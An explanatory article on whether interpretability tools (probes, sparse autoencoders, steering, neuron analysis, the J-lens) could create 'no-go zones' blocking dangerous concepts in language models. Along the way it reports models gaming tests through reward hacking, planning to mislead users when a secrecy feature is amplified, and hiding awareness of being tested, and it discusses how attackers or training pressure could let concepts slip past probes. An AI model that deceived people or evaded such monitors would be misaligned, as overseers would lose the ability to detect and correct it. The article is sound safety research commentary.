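# Could mechanistic interpretability create "no-go zones" that block dangerous concepts in AI models?

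## What would a "no-go zone" inside an AI model be?

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't choose the billions of numbers it produces, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers what the model will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent and how they produce behaviour. A "no-go zone" would use what they learn to intervene inside the network and stop the model from representing a dangerous idea, or from acting on it. The idea could be a way of making a virus more infectious, or a plan for the model to copy itself to other machines.

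The phrase is informal and has no known originator. The proposal behind it is well documented, usually in other words.

### How a network holds a concept

A model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, whereas the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

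Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum. In simplified notation, the vector after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the vector at the start, a_k is what the attention part of layer k adds (mostly information moved over from other positions in the text), and m_k is what the other part of the layer adds (mostly transformed information and recalled facts). The sum matters for a no-go zone because a researcher can see what each component contributed, and can also add or subtract a term of their own.

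Many concepts behave like directions in the space of activations. If a fixed vector φ stands for a concept, the projection of an activation h onto φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of φ strengthens or weakens it. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have also found concepts that no single direction captures.

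A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* lists "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples. Networks seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions by letting features share neurons, so a single neuron responds to unrelated things. *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes Anthropic's example of a neuron that might fire for semicolons in code, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers separate the features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features.

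People use features mostly for probing and steering. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding, subtracting or fixing directions in its activations while it runs. In a well-known demonstration of steering in May 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

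### Find, watch, suppress

A no-go zone would reverse the approach behind Golden Gate Claude, which turned up a harmless concept. Developers would instead turn down a dangerous concept, and only when it appears. *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk by Andy Zou, describes the general sequence: developers collect activations, find the structure in them that corresponds to what they want to detect, use it for monitoring, and then control the model by changing its activations or weights.

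For example, developers might want a model that maintains a company's servers never to copy itself elsewhere. They would record its activations on many texts about a model copying its own weights to an outside machine, and again on ordinary server work. The difference between the two averages would give a candidate direction for self-copying. While the model worked, a probe would measure how strongly each new set of activations matched that direction. If the match crossed a threshold, software would subtract the direction from the activations or stop the model before it issued its next command.

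Simple versions of a no-go zone already exist. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* describes a method that reads a model's activations on a prompt and steers them only if a condition is met. Users can write rules such as "if the input is about hate speech or adult content, then refuse". This goes beyond an ordinary filter because the trigger is inside the network. But the model still represents the forbidden topic before it refuses, and the method needs that representation to detect the topic.

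A no-go zone differs from the two standard defences developers already use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, while filters, usually separate classifiers, screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes work by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, notes that these defences guard against dangerous outputs but leave the stored knowledge unchanged. A determined attacker can therefore look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse.

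Blocking a concept inside the model may take less work than filtering text. An attacker can put the same request in Greek, in a cipher, in a photograph or in a fictional chemist's dialogue, and a text filter has to anticipate every disguise. If all of them activate the same internal representation, the defender only has to monitor that one. There is some evidence for this convergence. Anthropic's bridge feature became active on English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian text about the bridge, and on a picture of it. However, those inputs weren't designed to avoid activating the feature. A jailbreaker who knows about the probe has good reason to look for wordings that convey the request but keep the probe's reading low.

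### Where the proposal comes from

In its May 2024 announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some that corresponded to software backdoors, biological weapons, power-seeking and secrecy. The company suggested that developers might one day use such features to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, to steer them, or "to remove certain dangerous subject matter entirely". The idea closest to a no-go zone appeared in Perrigo's article for TIME, published the same day, which reported that Anthropic thought suppressing certain features might prevent jailbreaks. The article also described a small experiment that points this way, in which Claude wrote code with an exploitable bug when researchers stimulated a feature for unsafe code, and harmless code when they suppressed it.

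The company stated major reservations. It had found only a small subset of the concepts in the model, and finding all of them with the same technique would have taken more computing power than training the model did. Identifying features also didn't show how the model uses them, and nobody had yet shown that suppressing the safety-related ones made a model safer. Popular accounts went further. New Atlas' *World-first research dissects an AI's mind, and starts editing its thoughts* raised the possibility of developers making behaviours vanish and cutting ideas out of a model's understanding of the world, though its writer also wondered whether anyone can really delete a powerful idea. Much of the later research addresses that question.

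The best-known statement of the hope is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that people worry about misuse because it is hard to keep a model from knowing dangerous things or from divulging them. Companies can add filters, but the number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and the only way to learn that one exists is to find it, by accident or by searching. If researchers could look inside models, Amodei wrote, "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", and also to characterise what dangerous knowledge the models have.

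These two hopes differ a good deal in difficulty. Finding out what a model knows is an audit that researchers can do slowly, before release, and even an incomplete answer is useful. Blocking all jailbreaks has to work in every conversation, in real time, against people who are trying to defeat it. Most of Amodei's essay is about the audit. He compares it to an MRI scan, in which developers would scan a model, treat it with ordinary training methods, and scan it again. His forecasts are also about diagnosis. He would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and he gives 2027 as Anthropic's target for interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems. In the sentence about jailbreaks, he doesn't predict when blocking them will be possible or explain how it would work.

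It also depends on an unstated assumption in the essay that jailbreaks, however much their text varies, pass through internal states that a defender can recognise in advance. Amodei's figures are a reason for caution. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the known share at about 3 percent. A defender can use labelled examples to search for a particular dangerous concept without identifying all the others, but a claim about "all jailbreaks" also covers concepts that nobody has found yet.

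Others were less hopeful about even mapping a model's concepts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a sceptical essay from May 2025, noted that Google DeepMind researchers had announced in March that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described the same company's interpretability team turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. The setback for no-go zones is smaller than it may seem, because blocking one idea requires a reliable way to identify and act on that idea inside the model, which may be possible long before anyone understands the whole network.

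*Countermind* (2025), a later proposal for a layered security system around language models, includes a component called Parameter-Space Restriction, which would control which concepts a model can activate while it generates text. The rationale is that harm often comes from combining innocent concepts, so a filter for known bad outputs would miss a new combination. *Countermind* gives the example of a question about baking a cake, which might activate representations of heat, chemical reactions and expansion, all of them close to explosives. If the two topics share that many representations, a restriction tight enough to block help with explosives may well also stop the model from answering the baking question.

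*TRACE* (2026) presents a method that detects harmful content in a model's activations and then edits them, but it claims much less than Amodei hoped for. It tests the method on two English-language benchmarks and three models of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It describes the method as one component of a broader safety system and says that neither the detector nor the edit guarantees safe output.

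### Three aims under one name

A "no-go zone" could mean that a model never outputs dangerous material, never carries out dangerous reasoning, or does not have the dangerous knowledge at all.

The most modest kind of no-go zone blocks only the output. The model may compute a complete answer, as long as no one receives it. A filter can do this, and so can a probe that triggers a refusal.

Blocking a line of computation means interrupting the steps that lead to an answer. Amodei gives a harmless example of such steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". If a developer suppresses the "Texas" feature, the model may fail to answer. But the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is still in its weights, and the model can still use it when a question leads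 there by another route. The block also lasts only as long as somebody runs it. A company can ensure that when it serves the model from its own computers, but not once someone else has the weights on their own machine.

Removing knowledge means changing the weights so that neither a clever prompt nor a little further training brings it back. This is the only one of the three aims that would protect a model whose weights have leaked, but it is easy to think the knowledge is gone when it isn't. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

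The parlour game Taboo shows how different these aims can be. One player describes a target word without using any word on a forbidden list, and another player guesses it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had language models play with 194 Italian cards and enforced the ban at three levels. The first method listed the forbidden words in the prompt. The second set the probability of the relevant tokens to zero, so the model could not produce the words. The third did not tell the model about the ban, but suppressed the forbidden concepts inside it by steering its residual stream away from the features that matched the words.

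These are the shares of descriptions that followed the rules for Google's Gemma 3 4B, the only model that went through all three.

| How the researchers enforced the ban | Descriptions within the rules |
|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% |
| Forbidden words blocked in advance | 98.5% |
| Forbidden words caught and rewritten during writing | 96.4% |
| Forbidden concepts suppressed inside the model | 55.7% |

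Internal suppression had some effect, but it worked worst of the interventions, and a plain instruction did far better. Candussio and colleagues also measured how easily a second model could guess the target from each description. With Gemma itself as the judge, the target was among the ten likeliest guesses 21.1% of the time after internal suppression, compared with 11.3% after an instruction. They conclude that the suppressed model kept the conceptual associations it needed to give a good clue. Another possible explanation, which also implies that the concept survived, is that more than two in five of those descriptions broke the rules, and forbidden words make the target easier to guess.

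The experiment is a weak test of what internal suppression can do, because the researchers picked only one feature per word, at one layer of a small model, from the model's activations on a single sentence ("The forbidden word is…"). Better-chosen features might work better. Still, a Taboo card is easier to enforce than a real no-go zone, because the forbidden items are single words, the list is complete, and nobody is trying to get around the block.

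### Why a safe model may need the dangerous concept

A model often uses the same concept to avoid harm that it would use to cause it, so for many purposes a model in which the dangerous concept never appears is not the safest one.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature that becomes active when Claude reads a scam email, and they presume that it helps the model recognise such emails and warn the user. Claude normally refuses to write scam emails, but it drafted one when the researchers activated the feature strongly enough. A developer who held the feature at zero to prevent this might produce a model that cannot tell a user that a message claiming to be from their bank is fraudulent.

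Refusal seems to work in a similar way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the internal mechanisms of one of Anthropic's models, presents evidence that the model has a general "harmful requests" feature. The model forms this feature during finetuning (the later training that shapes its conduct) by combining features for specific harmful requests that it learned earlier from ordinary text. If so, the specific features activate the general one, and a model that has lost its concept of nerve agents may treat a question about making one like any other chemistry question. Whether it could then give a useful answer depends on how much of the underlying chemistry the erasure also removed.

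A no-go zone could also block defensive work. Engineers patch security holes using the same knowledge that attackers use to exploit them, and vaccine development relies on the same virology that underlies a deadly pathogen. Similarly, a model that cannot represent software copying itself between machines could not analyse a computer worm, and it is hard to see how it could follow an instruction never to copy itself.

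None of this rules out no-go zones, but it changes what most of them would have to block. For some narrow knowledge, such as the detailed steps for producing a particular weapon, removal may be justified even though defenders lose the knowledge too, or developers may keep a separate version of the model for trusted users. For most dangerous ideas, the intervention has to block a use of the concept while leaving the concept itself intact. A model should be able to read about self-replication, explain it and refuse to do it, but not plan it. The intervention then has to distinguish planning from reading, which is much harder than detecting the topic.

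### Four tests

A no-go zone would have to pass four tests, and a failure on any one of them would be enough to undo it.

The first is that researchers can find the concept, even in contexts they never tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an explainer on AI safety research, illustrates the difficulty with cats. Researchers who build a cat probe will not cover every context that involves cats, and the model might have separate concepts for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. Ethical reasoning is likely to be messier. Barez and colleagues add that networks may use concepts for which people have no words, and nobody can put those on a list of forbidden ideas.

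Next, the system has to tell dangerous combinations of actions from harmless ones. Copying files, renting a server and starting a program are all routine, and a model that does all three in a row may be making a backup or a second copy of itself. A detector for any one of these actions would constantly raise false alarms.

Suppressing a concept must also leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. This is difficult because related features tend to share neurons. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the film *Vertigo* close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example. Suppressing one concept may therefore disturb related ones, which for a dangerous concept include much of the science that people want help with. Anthropic warns in its off-switch work that certain dangerous capabilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method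 separates them cleanly.

Finally, the block has to last. Attackers will search for inputs that get past it, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. The developers' own training can also undermine the block. If they penalise the model whenever a probe detects a concept, the model may learn to represent that concept in another direction, or across many, where the probe no longer detects it. Even without such pressure, Barez and colleagues caution, identifying a mechanism and confirming that it causes a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control over that behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the one a researcher switches off.

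## Can a dangerous concept be found inside a model?

A developer who wants to block a concept first needs a way to detect when the model is representing it. Most interpretability researchers look for concepts to understand a model, and for that purpose finding half of what is there is progress. But blocking a concept requires detecting nearly every form of it, because an attacker needs only one that the detector misses.

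### More concepts than neurons

The obvious place to look for a dangerous concept is a single neuron. In a language model, "neuron" usually means one unit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that transforms information. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. If each dangerous concept had its own neuron, a developer could find that neuron and switch it off.

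For years, finding a concept inside a model looked hopeless because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no evident connection. In the best-known case, one neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept with a combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. In Astral Codex Ten's simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from three with three neurons to almost half a million with a thousand.

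The same idea has a geometric form. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Suppose that an activation h is a sum of concept directions d_i, each of length 1, and that f_i is the strength of concept i. Projecting h onto the direction for concept j then gives

d_j · h = f_j + Σ f_i (d_i · d_j), summed over every other concept i

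The first term is the strength the researcher wants to know. The rest is interference from other concepts that are present. The interference stays small as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts are present at once, and a single text usually covers only a few subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network with two neurons that behaves as if it had five, by arranging concepts like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so each concept leaves a reading of about 0.31 on its neighbours, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small.

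A defender also has to find these directions. The network comes with no list of its concepts, so someone has to work them out from the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover that list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) argued that the neuron is the wrong unit to study, and used an SAE to split the neurons of a small one-layer language model into features.

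An SAE takes in an activation h and passes it through an encoder, which multiplies it by a matrix of learned numbers, adds a learned offset, and sets every negative result to zero:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

The result f is the sparse code. It has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many times more entries than h has numbers, and for any given token nearly all of them are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few features that are active:

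ĥ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Here c is another learned offset, and d_i is the fixed direction that the SAE has learned for feature i. Training adjusts all these numbers, over a very large collection of activations, to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which measures how much the SAE's reconstruction differs from the original activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct the activation from any combination of features, and none of them would need to mean anything. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance. After training, they, or a language model working for them, look at the texts on which each feature is most active and name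 it.

Whatever the reconstruction misses is the error term, e = h − ĥ. The original model computes with all of h, so it can use information in e that no feature in the dictionary captures. In 2024, OpenAI researchers discarded e at one layer of GPT-4 by replacing the activations with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features. The model then performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The error term is a particular worry for a defender because the SAE's loss is an average over ordinary text. Reserving a feature for something that almost never appears there, such as the detailed steps for making a weapon, reduces that loss very little.

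### What a probe needs

A linear probe is much simpler. A developer collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at some layer. Training then fits a direction w and an offset b in

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training procedure adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the texts with the concept and close to 0 on the rest. Running the finished probe takes one multiplication per number in the activation, which is trivial next to the cost of the model. The developer also chooses the value of p that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more, and raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the probe wrongly flags.

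A probe reads the raw activations, so it doesn't lose information to a reconstruction error as an SAE does. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples, so someone has to name the concept beforehand. The probe then learns whatever best separates the examples of the concept from the harmless ones. If every example of self-copying mentions a server and no harmless example does, the probe may learn to detect servers instead. A probe can also succeed by using information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses.

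Probes can detect behaviour as well as topics. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the test that grades it. Goodfire also built probes to detect reward hacking in real time. This is encouraging for no-go zones, because most of them would have to block something a model does with a concept.

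### Millions of features, and still not enough

The most influential search for concepts in a commercial model is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's May 2024 announcement. Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent in the error term.

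The researchers tested whether the dangerous-looking features, which included several for deception, affect behaviour by clamping some of them, which means forcing a feature to a chosen value whatever the input. In one demonstration, they told Claude to forget the word "bread", and Claude falsely replied that it had forgotten the word completely. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict to a high value, Claude replied that it couldn't forget words on request. When they clamped a feature for secrecy to a high value, Claude's private notes contained a plan to mislead the user. These demonstrations show that turning a feature up can produce a behaviour. They are weaker evidence that turning it down would prevent the behaviour, because the model may be able to produce it in other ways.

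The paper acknowledges that its list of features was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. About 65 percent of that dictionary's 34 million features never became active, so its working size was much smaller. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be before a feature for it appeared. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. Much of the knowledge that a no-go zone is meant to cover appears in text less often than London boroughs do.

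### Why a feature may be only part of the concept

Even if the search finds a feature that is active on texts about dangerous pathogens, that feature may cover only part of the concept.

One reason is feature splitting, in which one broad feature turns into several narrow ones. This often happens when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, became three: one that responded mainly to the letters, one that responded mainly to the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. None of the dictionaries is the correct one. A developer who suppresses a single "pathogen" feature in a large dictionary may have suppressed only pathogens in veterinary reports, for example, and has no obvious way to tell how many other pathogen features there are.

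Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. A feature for words beginning with S would be active on nearly all of them but not on "short". The dictionary had a separate feature for "short", which also carried the information about its first letter. This happens because the sparsity penalty is higher when two features are active than when one is, so training favours a single feature that represents both the word and its first letter. In the same way, a feature for pathogens might be active on dozens of diseases but not on smallpox, because smallpox has its own feature. Testing the pathogen feature on a random sample of diseases probably wouldn't reveal the gap.

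Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs of about 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting points, shared only 30 percent of their features. The features that appear in only one run are not necessarily wrong, since there may be many reasonable ways to divide up the same activations. But a developer who searches one dictionary for a concept and doesn't find it has learned little about whether the model represents it.

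### Simple probes win

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the experiments behind its decision to give SAEs a lower priority. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. It tested each detector on prompts like those in its training data and on prompts from unfamiliar sources, which matter more for safety.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, both on prompts similar to the training examples and on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe.

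The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions, ĥ, instead of the original activations. This probe could use every feature in the dictionary at once, but on unfamiliar prompts it still did significantly worse than a probe trained on the original activations. The most likely explanation is that some of the information about harmful intent was in the error term, which a no-go zone built only from the dictionary would have missed.

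This test suited probes, because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. The main attraction of an SAE is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. That is a good reason to use SAEs in audits but a weaker reason to use them for no-go zones, because a developer who wants to forbid something can usually name it and write examples of it. The probes' success also has limits, because unfamiliar prompts are a milder test than prompts that an attacker has tuned to keep the probe's reading low.

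### Are single neurons readable after all?

The case for SAEs rests on the belief that neurons mix concepts too much to be interpreted individually. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence.

Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the model with the cat-and-car neuron. He blames its confusing later layers on design flaws, which weak tools made look worse. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in model size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99 and 100 percent. He also disputes the original example of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car there for later neurons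 to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

He thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call the mixture arbitrary.

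Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

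Other evidence, some of it from Cammarata and his colleagues, supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown in January that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. When the team set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the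 time when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text is an easy contrast. A defender needs to separate a passage on weaponising a virus from one on vaccinating against it, and the 95 percent figure doesn't cover pairs like that. Tigges and colleagues also found that their descriptions are most precise when a neuron fires strongly, and that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second role for tornadoes. An attacker could therefore benefit if the model carries a dangerous concept mainly through weak activations and rare roles, where the descriptions are less reliable.

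Shone and Dunlap examined both the inputs that make each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a defender would not have to learn a new encoding for every layer.

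In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single clear meaning, but the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. A developer searching such descriptions for everything connected with password cracking would overlook it. Switching it off would also interfere with questions about the New Testament.

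Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a defender may be able to interpret the parts of a dangerous concept, but would still have to find them all.

Shone and Dunlap's second paper tested whether neurons could detect harmful text. The researchers chose neurons by the passages that made them fire, their automated descriptions and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. DeepMind found much the same ranking. Neurons look most useful when a danger is too new for anyone to have assembled examples.

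### The sceptics' replies

Not everyone accepts that neural networks are clean. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the reaction to Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the idea is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the leading models' inner workings. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, because researchers can know what each part of a model responds to and still be far from knowing how the parts work together. Qwen3-32B also has well over a million neurons, so the 2 to 4 percent of poles that nobody understands number in the tens of thousands.

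The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9 percent, the figure Tigges and colleagues had reported. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But larger models must still keep more neurons in total, because they have so many more to begin with.

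| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested looks less sparse when the analysis includes a shared expert that runs on every token, which Goodfire had left alone. These findings show that a defender who wants to account for everything a large model does on a single token must consider a great many neurons, even if each one is readable. They do not refute the claim that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, which the group says it will test next.

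Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata's findings about neurons would be of little use for probes and steering, which mostly work on the residual stream.

### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

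SAEs and neurons give a defender a huge number of candidates to search. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead picks out a small part of the activations that seems to matter more than the rest. Anthropic published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026).

The lens measures what an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. The researchers worked out how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer L would alter the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J_L. To read an activation h, they compute

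lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J_L h))

where norm rescales the vector, U is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Each token in the vocabulary also gets its own direction in the residual stream, and the J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, can add up to. Nobody designed it. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, it emerged during training.

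The words on the list are often ones the model never writes. When Claude read search results that the researchers had fabricated, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick", including on prompts where the model's behaviour looked normal. Such words could alert a defender to a plan before there is any output to filter. Telling the model not to think about a concept is no substitute for detecting it. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they hadn't mentioned it.

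But the J-space holds only a small part of each concept. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but it had an outsized influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item from some category, such as a sport, and then swapped one part of the item's pattern for the same part of another item's before Claude named it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part.

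An experiment with Spanish text shows why a defender can't ignore the other 93 percent. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model therefore still had information that the text was Spanish, in a form that the swap hadn't changed and that was good enough to write the language. If dangerous skills can work in the same way, a model might carry out a well-practised routine while the lens shows no sign of it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility, and don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour.

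Anthropic published the paper with invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, calls the paper fantastic and is convinced by its evidence for a kind of working memory inside the model. He also expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and raise many false alarms, and would use it more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them. His most important warning for blocking concepts is that errors in the lens matter more when someone uses it to change the model than when they only use it to observe. Removing a J-lens direction will remove only a fraction of the concept, and intervening more strongly to compensate also increases the effect of any errors in the direction.

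The lens misses some concepts because of the model's vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so it can show only concepts that have a single token, and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Nanda's group repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with many Chinese tokens, and found that phrases such as "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences. He suspects that models with a mainly English vocabulary have the same concept, but the lens can't show it because no English token stands for it. The group reproduced several of the main results, but not those on arithmetic and poetry, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the replication contained mistakes. Nanda also reports that the lens works almost as well with 10 prompts as with a thousand.

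A reading can also show which concepts are present without showing how the model has connected them, as Gurnee and colleagues point out with the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight". Likewise, "copy", "weights" and "server" could come from a model planning to copy itself or from one reading a news story about another model that did.

### Asking for a sentence

A slightly older method from Anthropic does produce sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training goal for both is to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. They assume that a description good enough to rebuild the activation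 must contain much of the information in it.

The method needs no labelled examples or fixed list of concepts, and its descriptions can include who is doing what to whom. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

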